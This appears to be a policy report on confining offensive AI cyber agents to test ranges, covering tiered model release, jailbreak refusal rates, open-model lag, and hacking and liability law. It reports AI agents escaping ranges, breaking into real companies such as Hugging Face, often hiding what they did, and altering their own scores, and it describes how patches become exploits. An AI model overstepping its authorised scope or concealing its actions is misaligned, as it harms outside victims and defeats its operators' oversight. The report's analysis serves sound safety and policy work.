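A copy of the network also lets the firm test patches. Cybersecurity Dive notes that operators of critical infrastructure often run heavily customised equipment and struggle to test patches on it. A hospital could install a patch on a copy first, check that the equipment still works, and rerun the attack that the patch should stop. Testing patches this way could save more time than finding the flaw faster.

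However, the result applies only to the copy. If the firm adds a cloud service next month, the test won't have covered it. A close copy also contains the firm's settings, and perhaps its data, so anyone who stole it would have a detailed plan for an attack. Many operators also don't seem eager to let AI near their networks. Theori, which came third in DARPA's contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organisations to look for flaws when Cybersecurity Dive spoke to it.

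### Is a defensive-only agent possible?

Zhuo and colleagues want their defensive-only agents to lack an attacker's "dangerous action space". One objection is that finding and confirming a flaw is much of the work of exploiting it. To confirm the flaw in the haulage firm's mail program, an agent needs an input that triggers it, and that input may be most of an attack.

A test by OpenAI shows that the same system can find flaws and turn them into working attacks. In October 2026, an automated system built on one of the company's unreleased models searched the Linux kernel for flaws that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. Hackaday reports that the system found 2,300 possible flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them and turned 948 of those, more than half, into working attacks in the same run, at a total cost of about $1.2 million.

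That system was built to attack, so the proportion could be much lower for a model with less specialised training. The skills needed to find flaws and to exploit them overlap heavily but aren't the same. Anthropic says many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws but can't exploit them as effectively as Mythos Preview.

A defensive agent can also help attackers, because a published patch shows where the flaw was. In November 2026, Google's researchers reported that at least one criminal operation no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build working attacks even from clues that become public before an announcement. Every patch that an agent publishes therefore gives attackers a chance to exploit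 the flaw before people install the patch.

Holding patches back isn't safe either. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins, have repeatedly seen other researchers independently discover flaws that an AI tool had found. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. On balance, the evidence favours publishing patches quickly, since an attacker with a similar agent may find the flaw without seeing the patch.

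The best reply to the objection is that a defensive agent can know how to attack, as long as it can't act on that knowledge. On the haulage network, one agent could read the logs but change nothing. Another could write a patch and test it on a copy of the mail server that isn't connected to any other machine. A person or a simple program would then install the patch. Lazer and colleagues describe a similar proposal in which each defensive agent handles one narrow function, which leaves it fewer possible actions and makes training simpler.

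This works only while the defender controls the agent's surroundings. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it and connect it to attack tools, so Zhuo and colleagues' own point about published weights also applies to the defensive agents they say can be "safely released".

A released model would have to be bad at attacking, not just unwilling, and some evidence suggests such a model can still be useful for defence. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' tests, the small model alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker on MHBench and only one of 27 on a 15-machine training network. As a defender on MHBench, it denied the attacker as many flags as Opus 4.6 did, and it finished its first round of protective changes in three to five minutes, compared with four to fifteen for Opus 4.6. But on the technology company's network, where the defender had to react to an intruder, it failed to stop the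 attack. A model that is too weak to attack may also be unable to predict what an attacker will do next.

One of the two successful set-ups on MHBench was a single defending agent with full administrative access to every machine. An attacker who hijacked that agent would control the entire network without exploiting another flaw. An agent with fewer permissions is safer, but it may have to wait for a person to approve a change while an automated attack continues.

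Anthropic has tried a partial solution. Since August 2026, its strongest cyber model, Claude Mythos 5, has scanned code for Claude Security customers, and the company plans to build it into its partners' defensive products, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that these users receive the model's outputs but can't access it directly. This gives them the findings without most of the capability, and doesn't require training a new, weaker agent. The findings themselves are still dangerous, because a customer who scans an open-source program learns about flaws in software that thousands of others use, and could attack those users instead of telling the maintainers.

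## Does confinement help when similar capability exists outside the range?

The strongest offensive agents are general-purpose models with attack tools added. GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest range, and the same weights also run in ChatGPT. If the haulage range holds an agent built on such a model, the model that provides most of the agent's dangerous capability is also running outside the range.

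### Confining an agent and confining a model

The agent on the haulage range is a model configured to attack, usually with the cyber classifiers off. When the operator deletes the virtual machines after a run, that configuration is gone, but the weights remain on the developer's servers, where the developer uses them to serve other customers with the classifiers on.

Confining the model would mean keeping its weights away from everyone outside the range. OpenAI could confine the research model that attacked Hugging Face because it had never released that model. A developer is much less likely to confine its main product.

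Zhuo and colleagues propose assigning models to tiers but restricting agents to ranges. The difference hardly matters for a model trained only to attack. But a general-purpose model is also used outside the range, where safeguards have to prevent attacks on real systems because isolation no longer does.

Those safeguards are improving but still let some attacks through. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and this calculation counts only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts, so ten attempts might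 get the attacker noticed. Even so, a firewall on the haulage range that let through 8.5% of forbidden connections would be unacceptable.

### Release by tier in practice

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described the two models as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. It repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

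According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public can use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws but not to write exploits for them. The safeguards also redirect requests to do penetration testing or scan compiled programs for flaws to the company's Opus models. The restriction on scanning compiled programs matters to a firm like the haulier, which may not have the source code for the commercial software it depends on.

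OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra because it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In tests led by experts, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer.

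OpenAI first opened Astra's advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI then planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for vetted security professionals. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes two Daybreak tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red. Red customers use advanced or unreleased models to test systems by attacking them, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

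| Product | Who can use it | Main cyber restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | The public | No exploit writing, penetration testing or scanning of compiled programs |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted organisations, initially only in the US | Looser safeguards on the same model |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public | No advanced cyber work |
| GPT-6 Astra with its cyber features | Selected testers, then Daybreak Blue | Looser safeguards on the same model |
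| GPT-6 Cyber | Some Daybreak Red customers | Extra identity checks and monitoring; blocks on out-of-scope work |

Unlike the other top attackers, which are general-purpose products, GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is specialized. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained specifically to find and confirm exploitable flaws. The company says it beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI could confine GPT-6 Cyber's weights completely without taking anything away from ChatGPT's users.

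Zhuo and colleagues proposed tiers that would determine where a model may run, but the tiers companies use mostly determine who may use it. Approved customers can work on real software outside any range, so a criminal who took over one of their accounts would gain the use of a strong attacker without having to break out of a range. This is presumably why OpenAI added account security requirements when it released GPT-6 Cyber.

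### How does the capability spread?

In July, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The seven-month figure comes from the ranges, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

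Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research measured a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks to estimate a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August.

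AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open models would match the jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the US government's AI testing centre, found that July's Kimi K3 was still significantly behind the newest closed models. But according to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 and helped with offensive tasks without objecting.

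GLM-5.3 came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that it can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could in April. But if Barry counts back from GLM-5.3's release, the index puts it at the level of the best closed models in January or February, before Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues published their analysis for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open models. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but that hardly matters because attackers can remove an open model's safeguards.

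The gap between models on ranges also seems to depend on difficulty. The testing company Vals built two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article. A restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol achieved 81% of the objectives and a DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, where the agent had to go through one company to reach another, GPT-6 Sol scored 27 out of 31 (87%) and DeepSeek 21 (68%). An attempt cost $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek, so an attacker could try several times with the weaker model for the price of one attempt with the stronger.

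A thief who copied a closed model's weights would avoid the lag, and the developer couldn't take the copy back. Zhuo and colleagues warn that restricted models can leak, but they describe no theft of a leading model. The company policies that the Frontier Model Forum compared contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who would be the most likely thieves.

A range can make a model easier or harder to steal. If the haulage range runs the model locally, it needs no connection to the developer, but the operator holds a second copy of the weights that someone could steal. If the model stays with the developer and only commands pass into the range, there is only one copy to guard. For a very capable model, keeping it with the developer seems better.

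A rival can copy part of a model's skill without its weights through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers, often through thousands of fake accounts, and training another model on them. Anthropic has made this harder in Fable 5.1 by closing off one well-known technique. Withholding exploit writing from the public version should also help, because a rival can't collect answers that the model never gives. But exploit writing draws heavily on general programming skill, which a rival can still try to copy from the public version's other answers.

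Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came from different companies, but both made their jump in capability in April. If Anthropic had confined Mythos Preview completely, a similar model would still have existed within weeks. GPT-5.5's arrival didn't immediately give attackers this capability, because that model was closed too. However, one company's restraint can delay attackers' access only until the least restrained of its close competitors makes a similar model available.

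### What are four to seven months worth?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. How much the lag helps depends on how fast they can repair their systems. Suppose a defender with a restricted model finds a flaw on the first day, and attackers can find the same flaw once an equally good open model appears. If a fix takes *F* days to publish and *I* days to install, and the lag is *L* days, the system is exposed for *F* + *I* − *L* days, or not at all if the result is negative.

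The table assumes 30 days to publish a fix. The installation times for the company and the hospital come from the ARPA-H official's figures, using the midpoint of the range for the company. The other two installation times are invented.

| System | Days to install the fix | Days exposed, 4-month lag | Days exposed, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary company | 75 | 0 | 0 |
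| Hospital | 491 | 401 | 311 |
| Old factory controller, replaced after ten years because no fix exists | – | 3,530 | 3,440 |

Even the shorter lag is enough for the browser and the company. The hospital is exposed for most of a year with either lag, and the lag makes almost no difference for the factory controller. The owner of old equipment would do better to disconnect it from the network than to wait for a patch.

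The company's figure of zero is too optimistic, because attackers don't need a model as good as the defender's if they can work from the published fix. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos wrote an exploit for a disclosed Windows flaw in 31 minutes.

Open models can now build working attacks too. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. With about $1,000 of computing power, the model built attacks that could read files and steal saved passwords when someone just loaded a web page. The attacks worked on six recent Firefox releases.

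If attackers have such a model, the company in the table is exposed for 75 days instead of none, from the day the fix appears until the day the company installs it. Even the browser is exposed for two weeks. Finding flaws early therefore helps much less if installation stays slow, and a rush of early fixes gives attackers more to work from.

Defenders can renew their advantage by moving to a newer restricted model when an open one catches up with the old. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a leading model could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months lets defenders' models handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as attackers' models can handle. That lead is useful, but it lasts only if closed models keep improving, and each new generation brings more flaws to repair.

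The thousands of flaws that Anthropic's partners found are some evidence that defenders used their first head start. According to a social-media post reproduced by Mediafax, a paper found that 13 large US companies with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed about 120% more flaws than 267 Chinese technology companies, but only about 40% more than 26 large companies outside China. The 40% figure is probably the fairer comparison, because those 26 companies were more similar to the 13 with access. Anthropic also chose the participants, and the paper counts disclosed flaws rather than repaired ones.

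The record on repairs is weaker. By November, long after GLM-5.3 appeared, volunteers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. October brought so many critical disclosures that people began to call it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the rise in disclosures to take a long time to level off, though he sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. Some of the disclosures come from defenders finding flaws first, so their number isn't simply a measure of harm.

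### Defenders outside the circle

Restrictions that slow down criminals also slow down some defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August, many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can run open models with the guardrails removed.

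The choice of partners creates further inequalities. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among the 13 companies with early access to Mythos Preview. A small haulage company would benefit indirectly, when a large partner found a flaw in software they both used, but no one in the programme would have reason to look for the company's own weaknesses, such as reused passwords and forgotten servers.

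The companies have been giving more organisations access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, Ukraine and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access. Poland's computer emergency response team used the models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, which MikroTik then fixed. These examples come from OpenAI, which sells the models, but they show that access can reach beyond large American companies.

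Defenders outside the range can also use open models. For a few dollars per attempt, the haulage firm could run DeepSeek against a copy of its own network. But it would have no head start over attackers, and it would need someone who could set up the test safely.

The case for withholding a skill gets weaker once an open model has it. While only Mythos Preview could build complex exploits, keeping it from the public denied criminals something they couldn't get elsewhere. After GLM-5.3, the same restriction mainly affects people who follow the rules, plus criminals who can't or won't run their own model. Those criminals still matter, but there are fewer of them over time. Developers could sensibly relax each restriction as open models gain the skill it covers, and keep the strictest limits for skills that no open model has. Anthropic may already be moving this way, since Fable 5.1 can search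 for flaws and its predecessor couldn't. One drawback is that a single careless open release would then lead every developer to loosen its limits.

### Which risks does confinement address?

| Risk | Confining the agent to a range | Restricting access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A test agent attacks an outsider by accident | Prevents it if isolation holds | Little effect |
| A tester or client misuses an agent that has no safeguards | Makes it much harder | Helps, through vetting |
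| A customer misuses the public version | No effect | Helps while the safeguards hold |
| A customer's agent exceeds its instructions during ordinary work | No effect | Little effect |
| Someone steals the weights | No effect, or worse if the range holds a copy | Helps if fewer people can reach the weights |
| Attackers run an open or home-made model | No effect | Delays it by months |

Customers' agents get less attention than test agents, although there are far more of them. OpenAI monitors the reasoning and actions of Astra-class models in public use and can stop a task that appears to exceed its authorisation. These safeguards have to work on real networks, where no range confines the agent if they fail.

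Confining defenders' agents does not stop attackers who have their own models. Against those attackers, the benefit of a range depends on which weaknesses it reveals and how quickly someone repairs them.

The protection against accidents, by contrast, doesn't depend on keeping a capability scarce. If a test agent breaks into a hospital, the harm is the same even if criminals could have done it with GLM-5.3. Even if every criminal had a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, an operator would still have no right to let its own agent attack strangers, and a sealed range would be just as useful for preventing such attacks.

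## Which rules apply, and who answers for harm to outsiders?

The owner of the haulage range can let anyone attack its 26 machines, but not machines that belong to others. If the owner rents the physical hosts from a cloud provider, its consent may not cover those hosts. A contract between a developer and an evaluator has the same limit, because neither party can consent on behalf of a real haulier. Giving an agent internet access doesn't widen the permission. In August 2026, OpenAI described the authorisation for AISI's July test as covering only the simulated range, although AISI had deliberately left internet access open.

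An agent that escapes the range and breaks into a real company's systems does so without authorisation. Whether a person has committed a crime is less clear, because guilt under hacking laws also depends on what that person knew and intended.

### What do the hacking laws require?

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*. Its British counterpart is the UK Parliament's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* (1990). These are the offences most relevant to a range:

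| Offence | What the person does | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| US, § 1030(a)(2) | Accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information | Intends the access |
| US, § 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sends code or commands that damage a computer | Knows they are sending them and intends the damage |
| US, § 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accesses a computer without authorisation and damages it | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage |
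| UK, section 1 | Uses a computer to get unauthorised access to programs or data | Intends the access and knows it is unauthorised |
| UK, section 3 | Does an unauthorised act that could impair a computer | Knows the act is unauthorised, and intends the impairment or is reckless about it |
| UK, section 3ZA | Does an unauthorised act that causes or risks serious damage, for example to health or the economy | Knows the act is unauthorised, and intends the damage or is reckless about it |

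Suppose an engineer starts a run on the haulage range, and a faulty firewall lets the agent reach a real haulier's computers and copy its customer records. The engineer meant the agent to break into only the computers that the range's owner had opened to attack, so the case fits poorly with an offence of intentional access without authorisation. It fits the UK offence even less well, because that requires the engineer to know that the access is unauthorised, and this engineer believed it was authorised. Under section 1, the intent needn't be directed at any particular computer, which helps to convict a criminal who attacks whatever turns up, but the requirement of knowledge still applies.

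A court can't convict the agent instead. The CFAA's definition of a person includes companies and government bodies, but not software.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Johnson (2026) quotes Ohm in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* and explains that such a case is hard to bring because US prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he wouldn't consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the present law.

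The case would be stronger if the engineer saw on the gateway that the agent had reached a real company and let it carry on, because the engineer would then know that the access was unauthorised. A prosecutor would still have to argue that letting a run continue counts as accessing the haulier's computer. The UK law makes that argument a little easier under sections 3 and 3ZA, where doing an act includes causing someone or something else to do it.

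The UK law applies if either the accused or the target computer is in the relevant part of the UK. It could therefore cover a test in London that reaches a server in Ohio, or the reverse, as long as someone had the required knowledge.

It also criminalises supplying a program "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking offences, even if the supplier hacks nothing. That matters to people who publish offensive control programs such as ARTEX or Cairn. A publisher who merely knows that misuse is possible probably doesn't meet the standard, but this is harder to argue after police and security agencies have reported widespread misuse.

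### Could recklessness be enough?

Mondaq's legal analysis *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that prosecutors could use § 1030(a)(5)(B) by arguing that a company was reckless if it told a strong model to exploit software, switched off its safeguards and left it with even a restricted connection to the outside. But under the statute, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, so this argument seems to face the same obstacle.

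The analysis relies on two precedents. Robert Morris was convicted over a program he released in 1988, which copied itself across university and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let a CFAA claim proceed against Porsche over a remote update that had unintentionally damaged a car's system. Both cases support the idea that a defendant can be liable for unintended harm. However, Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers and Porsche meant to send its update to the car, while a range operator who believed the range was sealed did not mean to reach any outside system.

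Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that the first company whose agents broke out could say it hadn't known they could do that, but that after three or four cases no company can. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, describes a stricter test for legal responsibility in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. He thinks the company would have to be "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway.

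Calo's standard could lead to opposite results for a single run and for a whole testing programme. At the rate in Anthropic's review, about one breach in 23,500 runs, an engineer who starts one run can be almost sure that it won't cause a breach. A company that does 100,000 runs has about a 99% chance of at least one breach, if the rate stays the same, the runs are independent and nobody repairs the faults. A court that looked at the whole programme might find that the company knew a breach would happen, even though it didn't know when or who would be harmed.

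An appeal court has touched on who accesses a computer when an AI agent is used. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser includes an agent that shops on a user's behalf, and obtained an order to keep the agent off its site. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court rejected the order and treated a person, not the agent, as the one who accesses a computer. That leaves open which person it would be when an agent on a range reaches a real haulier. The candidates include the developer that trained the model, the evaluator that started the run and the client that ordered the test. Unlike a shopper who sends an agent to Amazon, none of them wanted the agent to visit the site it reached.

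Political pressure to prosecute may have little effect. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, but the order doesn't change what makes that access illegal. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

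Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". The article misdates one of OpenAI's breaches, so its account of the bill needs confirming. A new offence would also need to distinguish operators that took every reasonable precaution from those that checked nothing, rather than punish every operator whose agent escaped.

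### Can the victim recover its losses?

A victim can sue even if prosecutors do nothing. The CFAA allows a civil claim against someone who violates it if the case involves one of several listed harms, such as physical injury or at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Losses include the cost of investigating the break-in and any revenue lost while systems were down. If the real haulier spent $8,000 on investigators, that would meet the $5,000 threshold.

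The haulier would still have to prove a violation, including the required intent. The CFAA also bars claims for negligent software design, so the haulier would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law to argue that the developer had built the model carelessly.

An employer normally answers for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. Weil explains in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that this rule doesn't cover AI agents. An agent isn't an employee and has no legal duties of its own, so there is no wrong for the company to answer for. If the law did treat agents like employees, Weil thinks OpenAI would probably have been liable, because its agents were pursuing the goal it had set them. He compares them to a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while keeping order at the door, which the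 nightclub is liable for. The nightclub would not be liable if the bouncer left his post to attack a romantic rival.

Under current law, the victim has to show that the company's own staff failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Weil thought this would be difficult for Hugging Face. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means when testing such a model, and the defendant holds most of the evidence.

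Weil wrote within days of OpenAI's first disclosure, and the case looks stronger now because OpenAI has since disclosed the warnings it missed in May and early July. A victim of the accidental connection at Irregular might have an even easier case, because a simple check before the run would have found the fault. It would be harder to blame an operator for a software flaw nobody knew about if the operator had other layers of protection and responded to warnings.

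Victims' cases also get easier to prove over time. Calo expects that a first defendant could point to the lack of precedent but later ones couldn't, since proving that someone could have foreseen such an incident "shouldn't be so hard now". Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, a law firm's advice to companies that use agents, already treats such hacking as a foreseeable legal risk.

California's law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law seems to cover evaluators as well as developers, because evaluators use the model. The victim still has to prove fault, and the defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

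Weil prefers strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. The law has long applied this rule to keepers of wild animals, so a keeper whose tiger escapes pays for the damage even if the cage was well built.

The comparison suits a cyber range rather well. The operator chooses to run a dangerous agent, controls the barriers and benefits from the test, while the haulier gets nothing from it and doesn't know it is happening. Strict liability would also give operators a reason to pay for precautions that a court might not think of requiring. The main drawback is that a small evaluator might stop testing because it couldn't get insurance, which would leave developers to test their own models. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could solve that by agreeing to cover the evaluator's liability.

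Even strict liability helps only victims who sue. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said in July that his company wouldn't take legal action for now, though he wanted a way to hold AI companies accountable. A business that lost $3,000 would spend more on a lawsuit than it lost, so insurance or a compensation fund would serve such victims better.

### How contracts divide the bill

Developers and evaluators can agree between themselves who pays, usually through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. Suppose the developer has to pay the real haulier $200,000 because the evaluator misconfigured the range. If the evaluator has promised to cover such losses up to $50,000, the developer bears the remaining $150,000. The contract doesn't change the haulier's claim, because the haulier never signed it.

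The cap on the evaluator's liability affects how careful each side is. If the evaluator can lose no more than its fee, the developer has good reason to do its own check of the range. An evaluator with unlimited liability would be more careful but might go bankrupt, and then the developer would pay anyway.

Contracts can also prevent accidents. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were online, so a clause making one company responsible for testing the connection before each run might have helped more than any indemnity. In its August statement, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring and stop conditions. It also wanted clearer rules on who reports incidents to whom. AISI found the out-of-scope activity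 on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists responsibilities as a subject for future work. It mentions developers, deployers and users, but not evaluators. MeriTalk notes that NIST's plans have no deadlines.

### The October guidance as a set of rules

The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It uses the term "super intelligence" because a presidential order requires federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guidance is voluntary and sets no penalties.

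A control incident occurs when an agent significantly breaches its operator's limits without being instructed to, whether or not it harms anyone outside. An ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, so one event can be both. An agent that breaks out of the haulage range and steals a real company's data has caused both. An agent that reaches the range's scoring machine and changes its own result has caused a control incident without affecting an outsider.

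"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to do it. If a criminal hid instructions on a web page and the agent left the range because it followed them, the agencies wouldn't treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction helps engineers decide whether to fix the agent or keep the attacker out, but the haulier suffers the same harm in both cases.

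The incident in Irregular's test is harder to classify. The models were told to attack a simulated company, but they attacked a real company with the same name. This could be an instructed action that went wrong because of the operator's mistake, or a breach of an implicit limit, since the operator plainly meant only the simulated company. The second reading seems better because the definition includes implicit limits. It would also be strange if an operator could keep an event out of the statistics by giving careless instructions.

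Near-misses count too, which is useful because an operator will probably see many of them before it has a serious incident.

Before training, testing or deploying an agent, an organisation should carry out a structured risk assessment, and its senior leaders should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable. According to the National Law Review, one assessment can cover several runs. On the haulage range, a director could approve 10,000 runs of one configuration at once, though the approval should presumably lapse if someone changes the firewall.

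After an incident, leadership has to be satisfied again before the agent restarts. The organisation should check the technical controls and record why it decided to resume, what risk it accepted, and what it learned. If the incident happened during training, the organisation should also avoid a fix that makes the model worse. For example, penalising only the breaches that monitors catch might teach the model to hide the others.

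These records could matter in court. Mondaq advises companies to document who approved weaker safeguards and which containment measures they relied on, since a careful risk assessment is a good answer to a charge of recklessness. But a signed document showing that the directors knew about an open connection and accepted the risk would be strong evidence for the victim.

Under the guidance, the organisation should inform everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only passed through to reach its target. In the July break-in, that would include Modal's customer as well as Hugging Face. The organisation should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff. It should meet any legal duty to report to government, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA says the last practice is to publish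 details, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

According to the National Law Review, the practices are likely to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. If so, they may gain some legal force through negligence cases. The real haulier's lawyer could ask why the operator had no allowlist when three federal agencies had recommended one. An operator that had followed all ten practices could cite that in its defence.

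### Does the guidance protect victims?

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed, citing late notices such as OpenAI's to Australia. His company sells help with security incidents, so it has an interest in the subject, but the complaint is largely right. The guidance asks operators to notify victims "as early as feasible", but it does not itself set a deadline, penalize operators that ignore the request, or give victims a right to compensation.

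However, three technical agencies couldn't have created such a right in a voluntary document, and the transcripts they told operators to share are valuable. A transcript shows every command the agent gave, whereas a company that finds an intruder in its network usually has to reconstruct what happened from its own logs.

Existing reporting isn't well coordinated. According to Eurasia Review, there is no common international record of control incidents and near-misses, even though the developer, the evaluator and the victim may be in three different countries. A bill in the US Senate would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but a victim such as a haulier might still not hear in time to change its passwords.

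### Which AI laws are binding?

The new laws on advanced AI are mostly about developers.

| Law | Date | Main duties | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Evaluate the riskiest models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents | An evaluator that doesn't provide a model |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | An evaluator that doesn't train frontier models |
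| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | An evaluator that doesn't develop frontier models |

**The EU AI Act** requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them adversarially, which could include cyber tests on a range. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the EU's AI Office within five days, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. Meta declined to sign the code when it came out, but the Act still applies to Meta.

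The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, unless the test happens in real-world conditions. A sealed range is a simulated environment, so the exemption might apply to testing an unreleased model there. It isn't clear whether the test would count as happening in real-world conditions if the range were accidentally connected to the internet. Many of the models in the 2026 incidents were already on sale, so the argument for exempting those tests would be weaker.

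**California's SB 53** sets a high threshold for reporting. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, and the breaches at Irregular caused none of these. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and the test wasn't designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, because OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier and often tried to hide what they had done. An agent that guesses a weak password at a small company probably wouldn't qualify, so a developer could have a serious control incident without having to report it to California.

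New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline, but it wasn't yet in force in December 2026, so it didn't apply to any of that year's incidents.

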